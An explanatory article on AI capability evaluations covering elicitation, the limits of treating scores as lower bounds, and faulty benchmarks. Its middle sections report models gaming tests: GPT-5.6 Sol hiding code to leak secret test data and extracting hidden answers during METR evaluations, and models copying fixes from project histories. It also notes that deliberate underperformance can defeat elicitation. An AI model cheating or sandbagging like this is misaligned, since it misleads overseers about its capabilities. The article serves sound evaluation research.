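# Is One Capability Test Enough? When an AI Evaluation Result Can Stand and When It Must Be Revisited

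## What a capability score is a score of

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, grades the answers and reports a number, usually the share of tasks the model got right. Developers run these tests before they release a model, government institutes run them to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm, and businesses run them to decide what to buy. The same model often scores higher after someone rewrites its instructions, gives it a tool or lets it compute for longer. Its score can also fall after someone closes a loophole that let it pass without the skill being tested. So people disagree about how much a single result settles, partly because they use one number to mean several different things.

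### From a contest problem to a number

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a test ordinary enough to use as an example. Among other things, they measured how well several language models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, write programs.

A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. What it learned in training is stored in a very large set of numbers called weights, and a saved version of those weights is a checkpoint. A developer can offer several checkpoints under one name, so a model's name may not identify a single checkpoint. Yang and colleagues used Opus 5.5 through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, and requested high reasoning effort.

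The team took 100 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark. AtCoder is a programming-contest site, and a benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed way of grading them. Each problem describes a calculation and shows a few inputs with their correct outputs. The contestant writes a program that must also pass tests on hidden inputs. Thirty problems were easy, 28 medium and 42 hard. The team first checked that an official solution to each problem passed all the hidden tests in their own set-up.

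They also left out 25 programming problems that models had already attempted during the study's development. Evaluators call such practice tasks a development set, and the unused ones a held-out test set. Adjusting a method on the same tasks used to report its score tends to inflate that score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of public AI evaluators, lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes in the field.

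The prompt is the text that the model receives, in this case the problem and some instructions. Opus 5.5 also had a tool for running code in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, so it could try its program on the public examples before submitting anything. The scaffold is the software that carries the model's request to the sandbox, brings the output back, keeps track of the exchange and stops it when a limit is reached. Yang and colleagues, like many others, call it a "harness". The main limit was a budget of 131,072 output tokens per problem, including reasoning. There were also caps of 64 calls to the model, 128 uses of the tool and two hours.

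The model got one attempt at each problem, and the team repeated a run only if a dropped connection or a similar breakdown had spoiled it. Each program then ran against all the hidden tests in a container, a package of software in fixed versions, so that every program was tested under the same conditions. A missing or unusable program counted as a failure. Opus 5.5 solved 93 of the 100 scheduled problems, which the paper reports as 0.930, at an average cost of $0.028 per problem.

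Together, these choices make up the protocol. NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and every setting, because the score may be impossible to interpret later without them. The network's guidance builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's January 2026 call for comments on that draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

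### The score as a function

Yang and colleagues write the quantity that they measure as

A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B)

where A is the expected rate of final success, and each letter in the brackets is something on which that rate depends.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the AtCoder test |
|---|---|---|
| M | The model | Claude Opus 5.5, as Bedrock served it |
| π | The strategy for turning model calls into one submission | "Direct": a single attempt |
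| D | The distribution of tasks behind the test set | AtCoder problems from August 2023 to April 2025, in a set mix of difficulties |
| I | The information that the model can see while it works | The problem and its public examples, without the hidden tests |
| E | The environment in which its actions take effect | The sandbox and the software in it |
| H | The harness, or scaffold | The loop that passes code to the sandbox and results back |
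| B | The budget | 131,072 output tokens, with the caps on calls and time |

The paper calls π the "protocol", a narrower use of the word than usual, covering only how the model uses its attempts. Under another value of π in the same study, the model writes two programs and submits the one that passes more of the public examples, and under a third it writes a program, criticises it and revises it. In the wider sense, the protocol is everything in the brackets except M, plus the grading, which has no letter of its own because the word "success" already presupposes a grader.

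The budget comes with a small piece of arithmetic. If the model makes calls c₁ to c_T on one task, and τ(c) is the number of output tokens in a call, then

τ(c₁) + … + τ(c_T) ≤ m · B

where m is a multiplier that belongs to the strategy. Direct has m = 1, and a strategy with m = 4 may spend up to four times as much. This is a ceiling, so two runs with the same budget can have very different costs.

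The measured 0.930 is an estimate of A for one setting of all seven letters. Yang and colleagues state that it is not an intrinsic property of the model. Changing any letter changes the quantity being measured, and the new value may be similar or drastically different. For example, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that the same model can look competent in one scaffold and incapable in another, because the two differ in what they let it observe and do.

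A score may therefore reflect more than the model. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) imagine two large language models (LLMs) that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold under the same limits, the gap can be used to compare the models, but only in that set-up. If each ran in a scaffold tuned for it, the gap is between two complete systems, and attributing it to the models would take further work. They compare this to motor racing, where an engine's test-bench result and a car's lap time are both legitimate measurements, but the lap time also depends on the driver, the tyres and the strategy.

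### Elicitation

Capability here means what a model can do under stated conditions, not what it did in one test or tends to do by default. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes capabilities as skills, in contrast to propensities, though its author says he does not know how to separate the two precisely. The distinction is still clear in some cases. For example, a model that could write a certain program but declines to has the skill but not the propensity to use it.

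Elicitation is the work that people do after training to bring out a model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several techniques. With a larger budget and fine-tuning added, and with a contest problem as the example each time, the main kinds are these:

- Prompting: tell the model to work through a small case by hand before it writes any code.
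- Tools: give it a Python interpreter, so that it can run what it wrote.
- Several answers and a choice: let it write ten programs and submit the one that passes the most public examples.
- A larger token budget: let it reason for twice as long.
- Scaffolding: put it in a loop that returns every error message and asks for a repair.
- Several agents: have one copy of the model write the program while another looks for mistakes.
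- Fine-tuning: train it further on a few thousand solved contest problems, then test it on new ones.

Unlike the other methods in the list, fine-tuning alters the weights and so, strictly speaking, produces a new checkpoint. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* therefore treats it separately from prompting and scaffolding. With those methods, a developer can use one model to test many abilities, whereas this sort of fine-tuning targets one ability at a time. People also dispute how much of the help from most of these methods counts as the model's own ability.

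The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test recorded and the score the same model would reach with better elicitation. An evaluator can't tell how large the gap is from the first score alone. NAAIMES warns that poor elicitation may cause an evaluator to miss some of a model's abilities, while too much tuning on a particular set of tasks may produce a result that overstates them. Not every evaluator needs the highest possible score. Someone who needs to know how a customer-service assistant will behave on an average day should elicit the performance that customers will get.

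### What "final" can mean

Suppose now that someone calls the 0.930 final. They could mean at least four things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

They could mean the record. On this run, with this container, 93 of the 100 problems ended in a pass. No later discovery about Opus 5.5 will change that, and the only threat to it is bad bookkeeping. (That does happen. Elsewhere in the same study, software had entered a cost of zero for 12 runs of another model, and the team restored the real costs from saved files without touching any of the grades.)

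Or they could mean the estimate for this configuration, the value of A. The estimate of 0.930 is less precise than its three decimals suggest. Yang and colleagues ran each problem once, so they cannot tell how often the model would solve the same problem on a second try. The choice of problems adds uncertainty too. If the 100 problems were a simple random sample, the standard 95% interval for 93 successes would run from about 0.86 to 0.97. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, covers how to estimate "generalized accuracy", roughly the accuracy to expect on further questions of the same kind. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, this can differ from accuracy on the benchmark itself and needs its own calculation. More problems and more runs would make the estimate more precise, even if elicitation did not improve.

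The claim about what the model can do is less secure, as the seven failures show. Six of the seven programs crashed because they imported numpy, a popular Python library for numerical work that the container did not have. When the team added numpy to the container and regraded the same six programs, unchanged, all six passed and the score rose to 0.990.

Yang and colleagues kept 0.930 as the official score, which was a defensible choice. The prompt did not forbid any library, but it offered a tool for running code in the same sandbox, and one trial run would have revealed the problem. Opus 5.5 submitted all six programs without running them. No other model in the study imported numpy.

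So what can Opus 5.5 do? If the claim is about finding the right method and writing it down correctly, 0.990 is the better guide. If it is about delivering a program that works on an unfamiliar machine, the crashes were real failures and 0.930 is fair. Comparisons with other models move as well. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 0.990 on the same problems with one attempt each, which puts Opus 5.5 either six points behind it or level with it. The record is final in every one of these readings, while the claim about capability stays open until someone says which capability they mean. (Even then a failure proves less than a success does.)

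Last, "final" could describe the basis for a decision. A firm that has numpy on all its machines and wants a model that solves at least 95% of such problems should care which of the two figures it uses. A firm that needs only 90% can use either, since both figures meet that requirement. In safety work, the decision often depends on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards. Evaluators may keep a safety margin below it to allow for ability they have not yet elicited. A decision can thus be settled while the exact capability is still in doubt. But even a very precise estimate doesn't help with a decision about a different sort of task.

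### Reasons to look again

People reopen a result for four main reasons, and each has its own effect on the old number.

One is better elicitation. If somebody adds a line to the prompt telling the model to run its program before submitting, the model might notice the missing library and write the six programs another way. The 0.930 would still be correct for the old prompt, but it would no longer be the best evidence of what the model can do.

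A faulty test does more damage, because the old score may never have supported the claim based on it. The fault can be in the task, the environment or the grader, and it can raise or lower the score. The missing numpy was a fault that lowered the score only if you think the library belonged in the container. Otherwise, only better elicitation could help. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes how faults typically raise a score in three steps: the protocol exposes a shortcut, the model exploits it, and readers then credit the score to the intended skill. For example, if the hidden tests had been in a readable file in the sandbox, a model could have copied the expected outputs. The paper's criterion for a sound test is that success must require the intended skill.

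Sometimes the model itself has changed. The developer may train it further and keep the name, or the company that hosts it may compress the weights to save money, which can weaken it. NAAIMES notes that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, and it advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and look into any large discrepancy. The old score still applies to the old model, but evaluators have to find out how well it describes the changed one.

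Sometimes only the use has changed. A score from one attempt per problem is a poor guide for a customer who lets the model try a thousand times, or who connects it to systems it could not reach in the test. AISI describes scheduling tests in response to significant changes after a model's release, and its examples span these categories. A major update changes the model, a new link to web search changes what people can do with it, and a fine-tuning service gives every customer a stronger means of elicitation, including customers the original evaluators had never thought to imitate.

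## Why a pass and a failure carry different weight

Solving a problem shows that a model can solve it, but a failure may mean either that the model can't or that it lacked the right prompt, tool or budget. Many people who work on evaluations therefore treat a score as a lower bound on what a model can do. This reasoning is sound for failures, although some people wrongly conclude from it that failures provide no evidence at all. It is less safe for successes, because many of them turn out not to demonstrate the ability they seemed to.

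### The argument

While testing OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model generate text. Gwern added that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, he nearly always found a prompt and settings that eventually worked, so he considered the failure his own.

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* shows how a failed test can understate a model's ability. When somebody asked GPT-3 how many bonks are in a quoit, it answered that there are three. The prompt hadn't said that it could reject a question, and users found that GPT-3 could tell nonsense from real questions when the prompt did say so.

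Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. If a model succeeds at a task in a valid test, it has the ability to do that task.
2. If it fails, the evaluator has learned only that this protocol did not produce a success.
3. Nobody can try every protocol.
4. So a score is a lower bound, a level that the model reaches at least.

In symbols, keep the model and the tasks fixed and write the success rate A as A(p), where p is the protocol. Let P be all the protocols that someone is willing to count. The best the model can do is the largest value of A(p) anywhere in P. If an evaluator tests only one protocol, p₀, then

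A(p₀) ≤ max A(p), taken over all p in P

and the difference between the two sides is the elicitation gap. (P needs some limits. A protocol that puts the answer in the prompt would give every model a perfect score.)

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, make a strong version of this argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They say that a success "conclusively establishes" an ability, but that no amount of further testing of the current kind can establish an upper bound on a model's ability, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance. In one of their examples, a new scaffold took GPT-4 Turbo from exploiting 5% of one class of software flaws to exploiting 71% on a single attempt. They also point out that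 models learn from what they read during a task, so a model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous job might pick up what it lacks while doing the job.

### What a failure is worth

Barnett and Thiergart say that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that the ability is missing. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard the evaluator tried to elicit the ability.

Suppose that before any test you think a model has a 30% chance of having some ability. An evaluator makes a light effort to bring it out, perhaps one plain prompt, which misses the ability half the time when it is there. Of 100 such models, 30 have the ability, and the light effort finds it in 15 of them. The other 15 fail along with the 70 that can't do the task, so 15 of the 85 failures, about 18%, come from capable models. If the evaluator instead makes a strong effort that misses only one capable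 model in ten, 3 capable models fail along with the 70, which is 3 of 73 failures, or about 4%.

The general rule is short. If q is the probability of the ability before the test and m is the chance that the test misses it, then after a failure

P(capable | failure) = q·m / (q·m + 1 − q)

or, in betting terms, the odds that the model is capable get multiplied by m. (This assumes that a model without the ability always fails, which I'll come back to shortly, since it is not always so.)

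The weight of a failure therefore depends only on the miss rate, m. At m = 1, a failure provides no evidence. Nobody can try every protocol, so m never reaches zero. The probability that the model has the capability despite failing never reaches zero either, though it can get close.

| Chance of the ability before the test | After a failure with light effort (m = 0.5) | After a failure with strong effort (m = 0.1) |
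|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 18% | 4% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% |

In the bottom row, nearly everyone expected the model to succeed, so a failure despite a strong effort still leaves the odds that it has the capability close to even.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate m. Someone who thinks an effort is equally likely to have been light or strong should use 0.3, which gives about 11%. Running the same plain prompt ten more times adds little if the model fails for the same reason each time, but a different method may succeed where that prompt failed. If a model underperforms on purpose, m could stay near 1 no matter how much the evaluator prompts it.

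Evaluators also don't always need to search all of P. In Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024), the standard depends on the danger. If the worry is that people will misuse a model, evaluators only have to be better than those people at bringing out its abilities. A developer can arrange this by giving evaluators fine-tuning access and a version without safety training, while giving the public only monitored access. This advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. If the worry is that a model will act on its own, evaluators have no human misusers to compare themselves with. They would have to get close to the model's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim to have done so. They want regulators to make developers state that their elicitation was adequate and defend that statement. In the terms above,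 a developer would have to give a value for m and reasons to believe it.

### Passes that prove less than they seem to

The claim about successes applies only to valid ones. Suppose that models without the ability pass one time in ten. With the same 30% starting point and the same light effort, 15 capable models and 7 incapable ones out of 100 would pass, so a pass leaves you only 68% sure that a model is capable. If the test is a single question with four possible answers, a model that guesses passes a quarter of the time, and the figure drops to 46%. Asking more questions soon deals with guessing, unless someone reports only the best of many runs. It doesn't help if the model saw the answers in training, cheats, or has a grader that accepts bad work.

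The clearest case of cheating so far involves GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same kind of scaffold. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

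The horizon then depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

A run in which the model finds the answer through a shortcut is a success at something, possibly something worrying, but it is no evidence that the model can do the task. It is also weak evidence of inability, since the model may never have tried to do the task without the shortcut. Counting these runs as failures gives a cautious estimate of the model's performance without shortcuts under this protocol. Leaving them out, though it sounds more neutral, removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The interval then stretches to 11,400 hours,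 more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so a different protocol might have produced more honest attempts. To judge the risk, METR turned to other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and to the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

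### Corrections that lowered scores

If a reported figure were strictly a lower bound, measuring again could only raise it. METR's time horizons have gone both ways.

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models after enlarging its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. It also switched to different software for running the tests. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, from 289 to 320. The horizons of two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With these changes, METR's estimate of how quickly horizons had doubled since 2023 went from every 165 days to every 131.

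Better elicitation explains little of this. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and random noise, and less to the new software. GPT-4o and o3 scored slightly higher in the old software on the original tasks, and METR suspects that its old scaffold suited them better. GPT-4 had not lost any ability between the two measurements, and its earlier successes were still real, but METR was now averaging over a somewhat different set of tasks.

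The second correction, in March, did not involve running any model again. To get a horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explained that its fitting method had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

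An experiment by METR also shows how far a horizon is from a lower bound. METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, originally about 12 hours, as if the model had succeeded in every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the results were now strictly better. A few stray failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to keep the curve low at long task lengths. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

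Which tasks are in the suite can matter even more. METR's time horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when it used only the private tasks. METR guesses that a handful of tasks can swing the result. Contamination, where a model has trained on test material, could also explain the drop, because the tasks that made the difference were public. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 seems to be good at that type of task generally. Most of the other reasonable choices METR tried also lowered the time horizons for recent models, though these generally stayed within the published intervals, which are very wide.

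### Tests that err in both directions

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, had some faults that raised scores and others that lowered them. Each task gives the model a real problem report from an open-source project and the code as it stood before the fix. The model writes a change, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers screen an earlier benchmark for unfair tasks. At the time, OpenAI said that evaluators needed to examine the tests to avoid underestimating or overestimating models.

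The screening missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were not in the problem report. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. These flaws lower scores and affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

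Contamination pushed scores up. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem report did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the project's release notes. For some tasks, every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the problem report. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, so no corrected figure shows whether contamination raised scores more than tests that rejected correct work lowered them. The audit of test quality also covered only tasks that o3 had been failing, so it was more likely to find tests that reject correct work than tests that accept bad work.

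OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Overly strict tests and incomplete instructions were again causing good fixes to be rejected, but some tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's AI-assisted review. OpenAI again did not publish corrected scores.

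Some models had also been looking up the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) relays figures from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes in its "Max" setting came from retrieving the fix. When Cursor sealed the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

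If 63% of the successes were retrieved, they made up about 55 points of the original score, yet the score fell by only 14 points when retrieval was closed off. The model therefore seems able to solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer, though some of the remaining passes may still come from memory or lenient tests. This is also a reason to doubt that GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated.

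Scores rose when errors were corrected in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the share of problems with errors at 42%, and reported that scores were higher across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. An earlier entry in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows how an error can penalise a model. One public sample problem was misworded, and several models had correctly answered the question as written rather than the one Epoch had intended.

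### What survives of the asymmetry

Passes and failures still differ, mainly in how much work it takes to check them. To check a pass, someone reads the record of the run, looks for signs that the model found or remembered the answer, and inspects the grader. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR flags suspicious runs by software and by hand, and several people then review them before it settles the scores. This kind of check can go wrong, but it can be finished. Checking a failure also starts with the grader and the environment, but it then requires a search for a better protocol, which has no natural end.

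A checked pass can establish that a model can do a particular task under particular conditions. It is weaker evidence about other tasks because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, real-world tasks don't come from a standardised test set.

The asymmetry also doesn't imply that the true figure is higher than the published one. The inequality A(p₀) ≤ max A(p) compares true success rates on a fixed set of tasks with sound grading. A published number may come from a flawed grader, a changed set of tasks or a badly fitted curve, and any of these can leave it too high. Even when the inequality holds, it doesn't show whether better elicitation would add one point or sixty. The only way to find out is to try better elicitation and look at the results others got when they tried it.

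## How prompts, tools and scaffolds have changed results

Some re-tests have multiplied a model's score, while others have not changed it. Much of the difference seems to come from what the model lacked in the first test, such as room to reason or a memory of its own earlier steps.

### Writing out the reasoning

The easiest change to make is to the prompt. In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which they gave language models a few solved examples with the reasoning written out, and the models then reasoned the same way about new questions. On two sets of math word problems, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model gained more from this prompting than from an increase in size to 540 billion parameters.

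Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used results like this to compare techniques that otherwise had little in common. Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C, apply the technique and note the score. If a model without the technique would need computation C′ to reach the same score, then

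compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Both versions of PaLM were trained on the same amount of text, so their training computation was roughly proportional to their number of weights. On those problems, chain-of-thought prompting therefore helped as much as increasing training computation by a factor of at least 540/62, or roughly 9.

Most of the techniques the team reviewed improved performance as much as multiplying the training computation by more than 5 would, and some as much as multiplying it by more than 20. Both figures are minimums, and the gain depends heavily on the task. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on mathematics and factual questions, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Toolformer also had a translation tool, but its translations didn't improve significantly.

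Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. They warn that the original researchers may have picked benchmarks that exaggerated the benefit of a new technique. A gain can also look large because extra training barely helps on that benchmark, which makes almost any improvement seem equivalent to a huge amount of computation. One of their calculations came out at 1,200,000, which made them suspect the method.

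They also found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting in newer models. That trend seems to have continued. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the prompt typically has little effect on how modern reasoning models do on simple question-and-answer benchmarks. These models already reason before they answer, so prompting them to do so adds less.

### Two hacking benchmarks, tested again

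In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought part of it was unrealistically hard. In that part, the model received a program's full source code and had to reply with one string that would crash or exploit the program. It couldn't try anything out, and the required format left no room for reasoning. Meta's researchers concluded that the models had "a ways to go before performing well on this benchmark" and, in their present state, were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

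Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold named Naptime, in which the model could reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and software checked whether the attack had worked. They also re-ran Meta's prompt on the same models, giving it the same number of attempts, which makes the comparison unusually clean. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo:

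| Test | Set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow | Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | Meta's prompt, with better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Advanced memory corruption | Naptime | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| The same, with an easy shortcut removed | Meta's prompt, with better crash detection | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
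| The same, with an easy shortcut removed | Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The first two rows cover the case that Barnett and Thiergart cite, in which GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71%. Meta published the 5% figure, and Glazunov and Brand got a slightly lower score when they repeated the test. These scores understate the difference, because a model could earn half marks by producing an input of about the right length, and every success with Meta's prompt in the repeat test earned only half marks in this way.

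The results on the memory-corruption tests are less dramatic. Project Zero's headline result was that the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but several things changed between those two scores. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper. Adding a tool that detects memory errors more reliably doubled that to 0.32 with the old prompt. When the model had one attempt, the Naptime scaffold then added only 0.04. The scaffold helped much more when the model could try many times, but some of those successes came from a shortcut, because a number of the test programs crashed on any unexpected character. With the shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo's top score was 0.55.

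Weaker models gained less, and at least one of them lacked a simple instruction. Meta's prompt for the buffer-overflow tests left out that the model had to exploit a flaw, and so did Naptime's initial prompt. Without that instruction, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 in 20 attempts. After Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, it scored up to 0.72.

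So Meta's claim about the benchmark did not hold, at least for the stronger models. Its claim about practical consequences held up better, since Glazunov and Brand also thought these tools needed substantial progress before they could matter to a security researcher's daily work. They were judging the models of 2024, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, reports 100% on a benchmark named ExploitBench.

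Later in 2024, the non-profit Palisade Research did something similar with InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden string called a flag. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 exercises it used, or 29%, which suggested weak hacking ability. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 81 of 85, or 95%.

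People can easily mistake these two figures for a before and an after. Palisade used OpenAI's models, so nobody re-tested Gemini 1.0, and the two teams left out different exercises. Palisade's own baselines offer a fairer comparison. In a scaffold close to the benchmark's original one, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 exercises in one attempt and 43 when it had ten attempts at each. In Palisade's improved scaffold, with GPT-4o doing all the work, it solved 79 with only five attempts at each. (The record of 81 needed another model, o1-preview, to write the plans.)

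The improvements were simple. The model wrote down a thought before each action, made a plan partway through, used a fixed output format and could take 30 turns instead of 10. Turtayev and colleagues also preinstalled the software that it kept trying to use. When they undid single changes in the final set-up, the model solved between two and eight fewer exercises each time, so no single change explains the gain. They also tried Tree of Thoughts, a much more elaborate method that explores several approaches in parallel, and it did no better than the simpler scaffold.

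The researchers worried that the models had seen some answers in training, because an agent sometimes submitted a flag from a different exercise. When asked to submit flags without solving anything, the agent got nine right, though seven of those may have been easy. GPT-4o had the same training in both scaffolds, so memory alone can't readily explain the rise from 43 to 79. The team also used its logs from this benchmark to improve the scaffold and describes no held-out test set, so the 95% may be inflated.

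### How much was left after OpenAI's own training

Project Zero and Palisade both set out to beat an earlier score. In March 2024, METR published a study designed to measure the elicitation gap itself. METR wanted to know how much extra ability a modest further effort might unlock, because evaluators would need a safety margin at least that large.

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups, including programming puzzles, repairs to broken servers, science questions and estimation problems. It had not used any of these tasks to develop its scaffolds. It first tested the raw version of GPT-4, which had not yet had the post-training that makes a model follow instructions. It then tested two released versions in the same basic scaffold, which offered little more than a way to run commands and Python code. Finally, it improved the scaffold around the later release. The most sophisticated version had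 tools for browsing and editing files, and it generated eight possible actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one.

| Model and scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training improved results about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant, but if you treat the two results as independent, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to about 16 points. The budget of 500,000 tokens per task probably did not limit the agents, since their success rates had levelled off by that point.

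An early result can be far too low. In the study, someone who tested only the raw model would have reported 5% for a system that soon reached 30%. But the study also suggests that once a developer has done competent post-training, outsiders may find it hard to improve performance much further. METR drew this conclusion tentatively and still expected "substantial headroom to remain".

METR also gave reasons to doubt the sizes of both gains. It had spent only a day or two prompting the raw model, so 5% was probably too low, which would exaggerate OpenAI's contribution. It had chosen some groups of tasks partly because an existing agent could solve a few of them, which may have inflated the differences between agents. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it had not tried several obvious techniques. Dangerous abilities might also have more room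 for improvement than ordinary ones, since they may be further from what OpenAI had already trained the model to do.

Elicitation can also lower a model's measured performance. METR ran GPT-4 in two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, and both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold. An evaluator who used either one in good faith would have underestimated GPT-4.

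### Switching scaffolds on programming tasks

More recent comparisons suggest that the scaffold can still matter a good deal after post-training. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, switching only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* treats these as percentage points and reports scores from about 55% to 72% across the two models and three scaffolds. OpenAI later documented faulty tests in the benchmark, but a test that unfairly rejects correct fixes should reject them in any scaffold, so these faults don't explain much of the variation.

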